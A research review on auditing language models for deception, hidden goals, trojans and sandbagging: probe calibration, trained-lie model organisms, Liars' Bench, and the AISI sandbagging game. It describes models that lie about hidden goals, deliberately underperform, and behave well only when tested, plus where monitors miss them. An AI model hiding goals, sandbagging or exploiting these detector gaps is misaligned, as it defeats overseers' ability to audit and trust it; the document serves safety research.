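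The tests in an interpretability suite can fail together for several reasons. A probe, an SAE and an activation oracle may all read activations from the same layer while the model answers the same questions. If none of the questions triggers a hidden goal, all three tools could miss it. More varied tests should help. In TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden malicious behaviours in AI models, the evaluators found that combining detectors from different research teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*).

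An auditor can run the whole suite on the same known bad models and count how many pass every test, rather than multiply the tests' separate miss rates. The auditor should also count false positives for the whole suite. If five tests each wrongly flag 10% of sound models independently, the suite will flag 41% of them.

Adding more questions can fail for a similar reason. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a coding assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time, independently on each task, 1,000 clean tests would reduce the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a strategic model that recognises tests could behave well in all 1,000 and misbehave only after release. The tests would then not be independent chances to catch it, and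 a clean record would leave the chance of misalignment at 50%.

### From responses to models

A probe's error rates on single responses can produce very different error rates for whole models. Suppose a suite tests each model on 300 questions, and its probe flags 73% of lies and 1% of honest answers. If a single flag were enough to fail a model, about 95% of completely honest models would fail, because the probe has 300 chances to wrongly flag each one. The auditor could instead require at least eight flags, in which case about 1% of honest models would fail.

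Under that rule, a model that lied ten times in 300 answers would fail about 90% of the time. A model that lied three times would fail only about 11% of the time, even though the probe catches 73% of lies. A model with a hidden goal that told no lies during the test would be no more likely to fail than an honest one. These figures assume that the probe's errors on different answers are independent. If one model's lies are all unlike those the probe usually detects, the probe may miss every one.

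The detection rate can also be higher for the larger unit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2012), in *Detection of Rib Metastases in Patients with Lung Cancer*, found that bone scans revealed only 62 of 120 tumours that had spread to the ribs, but identified 28 of the 30 patients who had them. The rate was higher for patients because they usually had several tumours, and the scan had to reveal only one to identify the patient.

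Using the wrong unit of analysis can change published results. Cooney and colleagues re-examined a deception probe that had reportedly caught 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false positive rate. The probe scores each response by averaging its token scores, but the released code set the alarm threshold from individual token scores pooled across ordinary responses. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary responses would exceed it, the detection rate fell to 73%.

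Kaur found another ambiguity in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses. Readers therefore cannot work out what share of the responses were harmful, which matters more to users. For an investigator agent, the right unit is the whole investigation, because by Kaur's reasoning a hundred questions that each depend on the last answer make up a single trial.

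### From one population to another

An error rate for whole models may still not apply to the model under audit, because sensitivity depends on the kind of bad model. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tests a detector of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. With the threshold set to flag 10% of genuine models, the detector caught 10 of 11 runs with targeted sandbagging but only 2 of 11 with uniform sandbagging. If an auditor starts with a 10% chance that the model is sandbagging, a clean result would lower it to about 1.1% if the concern is targeted sandbagging, but only to 9.2% if it is uniform sandbagging. A single average sensitivity would hide this difference, and its value would depend on how many runs of each kind the researchers included.

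The TrojAI detectors, which looked for trojans (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off), judged whole models and so avoided the problem of units, but some still failed on a new set of models. Reese and colleagues describe four detectors that achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on one set of language models. On 12 similar models whose trojans worked less reliably, the detectors' performance varied widely and in the worst case was close to guessing. The perfect scores on the original models therefore gave little indication of which detectors would work on the new ones. In an earlier round with question-answering models, however, less reliable trojans reduced the AUROC of most detectors only slightly, with a median drop of less than 0.05.

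For this reason, Cooney and colleagues treat a measured miss rate as only one step in an argument about what a model believes. To conclude that there is less than a 5% chance a model believes it has a certain goal, an auditor must also assume the miss rate carries over from the test cases to real use. Whether researchers can build test cases similar enough to real use to justify that assumption is a separate question.

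### Why positive findings are easier to support

An auditor also has to weigh a positive result against the prior. With a prior of 10%, a flag from the test with 73% sensitivity and 1% false positives means an 89% chance that the model is bad. A flag from the test with 50% sensitivity and 20% false positives means only a 22% chance, so an auditor who reported every such flag as a finding would usually be wrong.

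A flag usually gives the auditor something specific to check. If a probe flags an answer as a lie, the auditor can compare the answer with the facts and look for evidence that the model knew them. In the *AuditBench* case of the model hostile to regulation, the SAE's error rates mattered much less once the agent had got the model to express its hostility in conversation. A clean result gives the auditor nothing specific to check, so the auditor can only run more tests, which may miss the same problems.

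Kaur expresses this difference as a likelihood ratio. Suppose an auditor gets a model to produce working instructions for a weapon and can reproduce the result, and the procedure would wrongly report such a success 1% of the time. The finding multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by about 100, which raises a 10% prior to 92%. A failure to get the instructions may barely change the odds, because a capable model might rarely produce them under the test conditions.

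Hidden goals are harder to check, because a single harmful action could also come from a habit or a misunderstanding. The auditor may need to see the model pursue the same aim in several unrelated situations before concluding that it has a goal.

Positive findings also lose their advantage when the question is how often a model misbehaves. Kaur considers a 520-prompt test that has to distinguish a 1% harm rate from a 0.5% rate. Finding no harmful answers would favour the 0.5% rate by about 14 to 1. Finding one would still favour it, by about 7 to 1, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to give about five.

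## Testing claims about deception

To measure how often a lie detector fails, researchers need examples in which they already know that a model is lying. The easiest way to get them is to tell a model to lie, and much of the early evidence for lie-detecting probes comes from models told to do so. Auditors worry more about a model that lies because of something it learned in training. Probes have caught fewer of these lies, though results from October 2026 suggest that larger probes can make up some of the difference.

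### The Apollo probe

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published the best-known lie-detecting probe in 2025. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained it on simple factual statements. They cut each statement off before it became true or false, as in "The blue whale is the", and entered this opening as if it were the model's own reply. They made two copies of each conversation, using the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) to tell the model to pretend to be an honest person in one and a deceptive person in the other. Because the copies differed only in this instruction, a probe that can distinguish them has picked up the effect of an instruction to deceive on the model's activations.

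Apollo reported that a probe achieved AUROCs above 0.96 on scenarios such as insider trading and sandbagging. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies, the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive ones.

This probe's detection rate fell when Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, corrected its calibration. They could reproduce the original figure only by repeating the error, and without it the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies in role-playing scenarios. If the scores stayed the same, detections fell because the threshold rose, so the original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. Apollo's code had pooled the scores of individual tokens, which can make the threshold too low because long replies dominate the pool. Suppose 950 of 1,000 ordinary replies have 200 tokens each, and the other 50 have two tokens each,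 all with high scores. The short replies supply only about 0.05% of the tokens, so a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed could be well below their scores. It would then flag all 50 short replies, or 5% of the total.

The Apollo researchers warned that the choice of threshold was unstable, and that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could greatly change the share of lies caught. This is a problem for an automated suite, because its builders fix the layer and the threshold before they see the model.

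The probe also flags some honest replies. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that it reacted to many harmless pieces of fiction. In another example, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose job is to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, and the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. Such false alarms would be common in audits that rely on role-play to tempt a model into lying.

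### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among many. Auditors can use a score that rises with any kind of misbehaviour to decide where to look, even if it does not detect lying specifically. Under the strong hope, a detector would support confident statements about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% chance that it does not believe it has a certain goal. The weak hope is enough for an auditor who wants to report "we found X", since other evidence can confirm the lead, but reporting that a model does not have X requires the strong hope.

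The case for settling for the weak hope is that auditors want to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. A model might also pursue a goal without being aware of it, in which case its denials would be sincere and even a perfect lie detector would not flag them. The case for pursuing the strong hope is that the most dangerous goals may require awareness. A model probably has to keep track of a secret goal to pursue it over many conversations without getting caught. Evidence of belief would also help an auditor tell a deliberate act from a mistake that is unlikely to recur. Which case is stronger depends on whether a model could do serious harm in pursuit of a goal it does not know it has.

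### Prompted lies and trained lies

To study lies told on instruction, Cooney and colleagues started with trivia questions that a model answers correctly when not asked to lie. They paired each question with one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty and one of 64 that encourage lying. The reasons for lying included pressure, role-play and plain instructions, and half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its story if challenged. The researchers ran about 5,000 of these samples on each of 31 open models, which ranged from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

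They compared four detectors. The first was the Apollo probe with its calibration corrected. The second, their own Did-You-Lie probe, reads the activations at the point where the model answers "yes" or "no" to a question about whether it lied in its last message. The third, a log-probability test, needs no activations. It asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the conversation and classifies the earlier reply by how strongly the model leans towards "yes" on each. The fourth was a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the chain of thought (the written reasoning many models produce before they answer) and rated from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the model had lied. A rating of 8 or more counted as a flag.

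All four detectors tended to detect prompted lies better in more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. That is encouraging, because the models that most need auditing are more capable than those in most earlier tests. But on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models in the set, the best detector other than the judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91, which Cooney and colleagues consider too low for the strong hope.

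The researchers then studied models trained to lie. They say a model lies only if it believes the opposite of what it says. A model trained to say that the sky is green would not be lying if it had come to believe the claim or was repeating it by reflex. They reviewed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

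So the researchers built 13 models of their own from two versions of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some secretly assume that the user is a woman, and some that the user is a man. Others invent academic citations, avoid helping with anything that might harm animals, praise themselves over rival models, flatter users who seem to work at Anthropic, or deliberately fail maths questions in English. To make each model, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour, collected the model's responses under that prompt, and had GPT-5.5 tidy them. They then removed the prompt and trained the model on the responses, including the reasoning.

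To check the hidden beliefs, the researchers kept only lies in which the model's reasoning clearly showed the belief, and they tested some of the models on unfamiliar tasks that made the belief relevant without mentioning it. For example, they asked a model to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The models built on the newer Qwen version used the secret gender in 78% of these cases. The maths models reasoned about failing on purpose on 94% of new maths problems.

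The table gives the median scores for the three detectors that do not read the reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Log-probability test | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Two of the three were close to guessing on trained lies. The best scored 0.65, about what a detector would score if it caught half of all lies and flagged a fifth of honest answers. The conditions were fairly favourable, because the researchers trained a new detector for every model organism and no model had been trained to evade detectors.

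The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance, although its balanced accuracy is not. Lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary conversations no longer separated the two. An auditor could find a better threshold using known lies and honest answers from the model under audit, but would then have little need for the probe to show that the model lies.

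The detectors failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt instead of training to give a model the secret-gender behaviour, the Apollo probe and the log-probability test still scored about 0.5. These two seem unable to detect this style of lying, whether it is trained or prompted. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training appears to have made the lies harder for it to detect.

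The chain-of-thought judge did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The test favored it, because the researchers had trained the models to state their hidden beliefs in the reasoning the judge read, then discarded lies where the reasoning did not show those beliefs. They discarded these lies because they had no other way to confirm the beliefs, so the score is weak evidence of how well the judge detects lies that leave no trace in the reasoning. On prompted lies, the judge reached 0.98 on several strong reasoning models but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning first. The judge is also a black-box tool that reads only text, so its success is no evidence for an interpretability suite.

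Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods but that the weak hope remains plausible. They also caution that their models may still resemble prompted ones, because the models learned from responses to a system prompt. Lies that arise differently during training could be easier or harder to detect.

### Larger probes and denials of a hidden goal

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Telling FIBS*, using seven of the same model organisms. They trained bigger probes on far more data. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts, half of them with a falsehood in the final reply.

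A reader could identify nearly all the falsehoods in the training data from the transcript or from common knowledge. For example, a reply might misreport a result shown earlier in the conversation. About three quarters of the transcripts take an existing conversation and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" If the earlier answer was a lie, "Yes" is a second lie and "No" is an honest confession. If the earlier answer was true, "Yes" is honest and "No" is a lie. A probe trained on all four combinations has to detect whether the final reply is false, because it cannot succeed by reacting to the word "Yes" or to any earlier lie.

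Their most expressive probe, the axial probe, is a small neural network. It reads six of the model's layers at every token of the last question and answer, while the Apollo probe reads a single layer. The version for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in the hidden-goal tests has 7.6 million parameters, compared with about 31,000 for six ordinary linear probes on the same layers.

The hidden-goal test asks each model organism whether it has a specific goal. Sometimes the goal is its own and sometimes it belongs to one of the other organisms. The model denies both, so one denial is a lie and the other is true. The researchers then remove the model's reasoning from the transcript, leaving nothing in the text to give the lie away. They append the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compute

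score = f(x, "Yes") − f(x, "No")

where x is the conversation and f is the probe's output when the researchers fill in each answer for the model. After a lie, "Yes" is false and "No" is true, so the score should be high. After an honest denial it should be low. The subtraction cancels anything about the conversation that raises both outputs equally.

Hollinsworth and colleagues added an eighth organism, called bird-labs. When the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer, this model steers questions about AI chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and denies doing so. It has no such goal when the prompt says the user is on the free tier. In the paper's main result, bird-labs and another organism both denied having the Bird Labs goal, and the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

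The results for the other seven were much weaker. The next table shows each model's AUROC with the axial probe and the share of its lies that three methods caught when the threshold was set to flag at most 2% of that model's honest denials. Self-report, the simplest of the three, measures how strongly the model leans towards "No" when asked whether it responded truthfully. It requires log-probabilities but no activations. The activation oracle came from Transluce, another research organisation, and used activations from every layer of the model.

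| Model organism | Probe AUROC | Lies caught by probe | Lies caught by self-report | Lies caught by activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird-labs | 1.00 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% | 35% | 42% |
| Flattery of Anthropic staff | 0.91 | 42% | 7% | 13% |
| Invented citations | 0.91 | 37% | 28% | 31% |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 17% | 43% | 44% |
| Secret gender (male) | 0.83 | 25% | 61% | 88% |
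| Secret gender (female) | 0.81 | 48% | 74% | 92% |
| Failing maths | 0.63 | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Median | 0.91 | 40% | 39% | 43% |

At a strict threshold, the probe missed 60% of the lies in the median case, despite a median AUROC of 0.91. If an auditor relied on one denial and started with a 10% prior that the model was lying, a clean result at these median rates would lower that probability only to 6.4%, compared with 0.7% at the bird-labs rates. The probe's median was also almost the same as self-report's, so access to activations helped little on average, though it did help with some models. For instance, the probe caught 42% of the lies about flattering Anthropic staff, while self-report caught 7%.

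To repeat this test, an auditor would need to know the goal in advance, because each question named one. A suite could work through a long list of candidate goals, but with 200 candidates and a 2% false positive rate, it would raise about four false alarms on a model with no hidden goal. It also would not test for goals missing from the list. The auditor would also need denials from the same model that are known to be honest in order to set the threshold.

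The auditor would also have to question the model under the conditions in which it deceives. When the system prompt marked the user as free-tier, the same probe flagged only 2% of bird-labs' denials. That is arguably correct, since the model has no goal to hide in that setting, but an auditor who tested only the free tier would clear a model that deceives its enterprise customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to using probes in audits before release. If a dangerous goal belongs to a persona that is inactive during the test, the model may not be lying when it denies the goal.

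The model that fails maths questions shows how much a prompt can matter. The probe's AUROC for its denials was 0.63, and the activation oracle also performed worst on this model. The researchers suspected that the model did not really believe it had the goal when asked about it with no lead-up, so they first gave it a maths problem, let it answer wrongly, and then asked. The AUROC rose to 0.93. It also rose for the other seven models, though only slightly for some. An auditor can use this technique only if they know which behaviour to trigger. In this case, a wrong answer to an easy maths question might have aroused suspicion without any probe.

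### Why the two results differ

Hollinsworth and colleagues describe their probes as highly effective in a setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective. The results differ partly because the two groups emphasise different measures. Cooney and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy at a threshold fixed on ordinary conversations, while Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasise AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. A probe that catches 40% of lies and clears 98% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.69, close to the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the threshold for these rates on each model's own honest denials, which should make the task easier.

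The axial probe still improved on the Did-You-Lie probe in a closer comparison on the seven shared types of model, with a median AUROC of 0.94 against 0.75. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. Using the larger axial probe therefore accounts for almost half of the gap when compared with the best single layer, and for all of it when compared with the worst. Any remainder could come from the training data, the wording of the questions or the choice of honest answers, but the researchers did not separate these. The axial probe also did slightly worse on the failing-maths model, scoring 0.70 against the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.74.

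Both research teams kept only lies in which the model's reasoning revealed the hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld that reasoning from the probe in their main tests, but they had still selected the lies the models were most aware of telling. If a model conceals a goal without explicitly thinking about it, its lies may also produce a weaker signal in the activations.

FIBS probes have also detected lies that no researcher planted. Models developed in China often give false answers to politically sensitive questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues put 90 such questions to five Qwen models and to Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and used a model without the same censorship to grade the answers. On all but the smallest model, every probe separated false answers from true ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. This is some of the best evidence that probes can detect deception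 that arises from ordinary training. But the researchers used only answers that the grader considered clearly false or clearly truthful, which excluded between 81% and 92% of each model's answers. An auditor would also have to assess the ambiguous answers.

### Liars' Bench and the types of lie

A model can lie about the world, about itself or about what it knows, and a probe that detects one type of lie may miss another. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, tests for this. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, in seven datasets, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026). In one dataset, a system prompt instructs the model to deceive. In another, the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In two more, the model is under pressure from a harmful request, and either picks a wrong answer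 to a question it can answer correctly or claims not to know something it knows.

A language model that judged the transcripts was the best detector overall. It failed when models falsely denied having hazardous knowledge, because the transcripts didn't show whether the models had it. An auditor might want a white-box tool for exactly these cases, but the only probe that detected the lies was trained on the benchmark itself.

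Other probes did worse than guessing on these denials. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples from another dataset and tested them on Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.14 at a shallow layer and 0.13 at a deeper one. Scores this far below 0.5 mean the probe usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. At the default threshold, it caught at most 1% of the lies, compared with at least 91% when the same model lied about itself. A probe trained on denials of this type reached about 0.95, so the activations do contain information that distinguishes these lies from honest replies. An auditor could also have done quite well by reversing the first probe's scores, but would have needed labelled examples to learn that they were backwards.

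Some of the errors may come from the benchmark's labels. Cooney and colleagues had a model check one of the harmful-request datasets, and it disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34% of the samples that the benchmark counts as lies. If the marked answer is wrong, a model that chose a different one may not have lied.

Moustafa and colleagues also tested whether it matters if the lies in the training data are fabrications, omissions or exaggerations. No type worked best in every case. For example, training on exaggerations worked best for detecting lies about the model itself at the shallower layer, while training on omissions worked best for denials of hazardous knowledge. Training on a mixture of all three was never best. Replacing activations with SAE features did not help. On Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, the average AUROC for denials of hazardous knowledge was 0.46 with activations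 and 0.42 with SAE features. A suite that already ran a lie probe on activations would gain little by also running one on SAE features.

Natarajan and colleagues looked for a single probe that would work on every type of deception. They trained 2,000 Apollo-style probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, varying the prompts, facts, layer and tokens. The choice of prompts explained 71% of the differences in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They then wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, from white lies to forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets, several of them from Liars' Bench. Apollo's original prompts gave a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best all-round probe reached 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

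Natarajan and colleagues picked each probe after seeing how it performed, so that last figure is an upper limit. To test whether someone could choose the right probe in advance, they generated new examples of each type of deception. The probe designed for a type beat the original in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight. Probes trained on examples from each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Lies seem fairly easy to detect for someone who has examples of the same type, but much harder for an auditor who does not know which type to expect. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them most and choose probes to match.

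This advice suits the weak hope better than the strong one. A suite could include a probe for each of 16 types of lie, but the probes' false alarms would add up, and a clean result would not rule out a seventeenth type. Average scores also make such gaps easy to overlook. Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 lie-detection competition described in *The Geometry of Lies*, ranks entries by mean AUROC over ten datasets. An entry could score 0.95 on nine datasets and 0.15 on the tenth and still average 0.87.

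### How much access, data and computing power help

Companies that resist giving auditors access to a model's internals might offer more queries instead. Whether this is an adequate substitute depends on how much each resource improves detection. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this using the instructed lies in Liars' Bench. The lies came from four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and the researchers trained a separate probe for each.

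They varied access, data and computing power. The lowest level of access was the text of the reply. The next level added a summary of its log-probabilities, and each further level added one hidden layer, working back from the output. Data ranged from 100 to 3,000 labelled transcripts. Computing power, measured by probe size, ranged from about 1,200 to 30,000 parameters. They trained probes 64 times at every combination and tested them on statements that had not appeared in training.

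Access to the first hidden layer, the one closest to the output, made the biggest difference, raising the AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data partly made up for a lack of access. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without hidden layers and about 0.06 with them. But 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layer gave an AUROC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 from 100 transcripts with one layer. Using 3,000 transcripts with one layer gave 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when data were plentiful.

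These results suggest that a company could compromise by sharing activations from one late layer and withholding the rest, but the right terms would depend on the model. With only the text of the replies, the AUROC was 0.91 for Google's Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral, the only model for which deeper layers continued to help. A rule based on tests of Gemma could therefore give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

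The compromise would also work only for the type of lie the probes were trained on. With full access and the most data, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on that type and 0.67 on new types. When models chose wrong answers under pressure from a harmful request, the AUROC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. On average, adding transcripts slightly lowered performance on new types of lie at every level of access that included hidden layers, and adding layers lowered it for some types. Goyal and colleagues think the probes were becoming more closely fitted to the effects of an instruction to lie, which other lies may not share.

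This seems to conflict with the gains Hollinsworth and colleagues got from more data and larger probes, but the experiments were on very different scales. Goyal and colleagues added more examples of one type of lie and never used a probe with more than about 30,000 parameters per layer of access. FIBS draws on 28 families of transcripts, and the axial probe has millions of parameters. If variety explains the difference, an auditor with a fixed budget would do better to collect a few examples of many types of lie than thousands of one type.

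## Testing claims about dangerous knowledge

A perfect lie detector could show that a model isn't lying when it says it cannot help build a weapon, but the statement could still be false. Auditors also need to find out what the model could do for a determined user. Developers can make three claims about this, and evidence from the model's internals is more useful for testing some than others.

"The model does not know X" is a claim about what information the model contains. An auditor can refute it by reading X out of the model's activations. Failing to find X is weaker evidence for the claim, because the auditor may have asked the wrong question, read the wrong layer or used too simple a tool.

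"The model cannot use X" is a claim about ability. A model might correctly explain how a software flaw works and still fail to break into a computer, which also takes planning, tools and recovery from mistakes. Activations are poor evidence of whether a model has this ability. The natural test is to give the model the task and help it do as well as it can.

"The model will not show X" is a claim about disposition. The model may refuse openly, or it may sandbag by appearing unable. A model that sandbags well gives the same answers as one that lacks the ability, so examining its internals could reveal something that its answers do not.

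### Moonshot's claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and announced that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. It was about to publish the model's weights and wanted to limit misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from the company's own test of how well models exploit real software flaws. A version trained with the material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

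An auditor could confirm from training records that Moonshot removed the material, but the model might still have the knowledge. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, so leaving material out of that training would not by itself remove what K3 had already learned. Further training raised the score by 57.2 points with the material included and by 47.7 points with it removed, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the gain.

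Direct tests, which do not require the model's activations, are enough to refute any claim that it cannot carry out attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had also tested K3 in July, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on turning known flaws into working attacks.

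Examining the released model's internals could help with the narrower question of whether it lacks the skills behind the missing 9.5 points or has them but does not show them. Nothing in the published scores suggests that the skills are hidden. But the answer matters because the model's weights are public, so anyone can train it further, and a little training might bring back hidden skills.

### The sandbagging game

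The UK AI Security Institute tested whether investigators can tell a model that lacks an ability from one that hides it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team built five models, and a blue team had to work out which of them were sandbagging and on which tasks. Each team had three or four people.

Two of the models were sandbaggers, meaning they underperformed unless their input contained a hidden cue. The researchers used the cue to confirm that the models had the ability they were hiding. With it, a sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task. One of the two sandbagged on most tasks by imitating a weaker model, and the other sandbagged only on hacking challenges. The three sound models could score at most five points below their original versions on the tasks in the game. However, the red team could give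 any model harmless quirks that might look suspicious.

The tasks covered reasoning, programming, hacking, science questions and tic-tac-toe. The blue team could compare each model with a small reference model it knew to be sound, but not with the other four. In phase one it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. In phase two it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

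To win, the blue team had to assign every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every sound model at most 50%. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that the referee scored at least 4 out of 7 for legibility (how clearly others could follow it). The table shows the probability the team assigned to each model.

| Model | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Broad sandbagger | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
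| Narrow sandbagger | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Sound model with odd phrasing | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Sound model that switched languages | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Sound copy of the reference model | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The team classified one of the five models correctly in phase one and two in phase two. In phase one, it accused all three sound models of sandbagging and called the broad sandbagger "the only model that should be deployed". Its stated confidence was probably exaggerated, since it could win only by rating sandbaggers at least 90% likely to be sandbagging.

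The copy of the reference model shows how much expectations can distort an investigation. The red team had padded the copy to look larger without changing its behavior. The blue team expected a model of that size to perform better, so ordinary failures, such as repeating a command that had already failed, looked deliberate.

Most of the phase-one errors came from black-box evidence. The team hoped that changing the prompt would improve sandbaggers more than sound models. An eight-point improvement on the hacking challenges did lead the team to the narrow sandbagger, but sound models often improved as much, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task. In an earlier trial game with simpler models and no odd habits, the team had caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

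### Why the team did not trust its probes

Probes were arguably the best method in phase one. The team trained them much like Apollo's, and their scores were clearly higher on the broad sandbagger than on the reference model across many tasks, at both a middle layer and the last layer. No other model showed such a consistent rise. The scores fell when the researchers supplied the hidden cue after the game. The difference between the two models remained after the researchers controlled for whether each answer was correct, so the scores did not merely reflect mistakes. Tic-tac-toe was a puzzling exception, because the scores tended to be higher when the model played well than when it blundered.

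The team gave these results little weight, partly because it could not tell from a high score what the probe had detected, and it had to convince a referee. Taylor and colleagues think a closer look at which words triggered the probes would have made the team more confident but would not have provided indisputable evidence.

Calibration was another difficulty. The team used a small set of ordinary conversations as the baseline for judging whether a score was high. Against this baseline, the sound model that switched languages looked suspicious, but it no longer did when the researchers used a larger and more varied set after the game. Even with a larger baseline, two requirements conflict. The baseline should resemble the test tasks, but the auditor also has to be sure that the model is not sandbagging on it, and a sandbagging model is most likely to sandbag on text that looks like a test.

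To validate the probes, the team told each model to underperform and checked whether the probe scores rose as performance fell. The scores did not rise for the narrow sandbagger, so the team rightly ignored that model's probe, which left no useful probe evidence about that model. Even a probe that passed this check could still miss trained sandbagging, just as probes miss trained lies.

Odd phrasing also set off the probes on one of the sound models. The team could identify the phrases responsible but had no clean way to correct for them.

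A fully automated suite would have reported the scores anyway. With a threshold based on the same small baseline, it would probably have caught the broad sandbagger, but it might also have missed the narrow one and flagged two sound models. That result would still have been better than the blue team's judgement in phase one.

After the game, once they knew which models were sandbaggers, the researchers tried other white-box methods. Probes trained on sandbagging did about as well as the deception probes and also failed on the narrow sandbagger. SAEs showed features for programming errors, hedging and refusal in both sandbaggers. But in the original model, which was not sandbagging, the most active feature on the same tasks was labelled "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the model had not refused anything. An auditor could easily have mistaken this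 for a sign of sandbagging. In an informal summary of the work, Taylor and Bloom say their quick look at SAEs may have left too much room for personal interpretation.

The probes did better on the broad sandbagger than on the narrow one. By contrast, the detector in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* mostly missed uniform sandbagging. A suite might therefore benefit from both kinds of test, although both results come from very few models.

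### Training restores ability but is a poor detector

In phase two, the blue team fine-tuned models on a single correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model, and measured how much the models' scores rose. The idea was that one example might be enough to bring out a hidden ability but would teach little to a model that lacked it.

This worked on the broad sandbagger, whose scores rose even higher than with the hidden cue. The team ran out of time to train any model on the hacking challenges. When the researchers did this training after the game, the narrow sandbagger's score rose by about 35 points, which they believe would have persuaded the team.

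But models that were not sandbagging also improved. The model with odd phrasing gained 10 points on science questions, so the team kept suspecting it. The reference model gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. The size of a gain also did not reliably show how much a model had been hiding. The hidden cue raised the narrow sandbagger's hacking score by only 13 points, so much of its 35-point gain may have been ordinary improvement.

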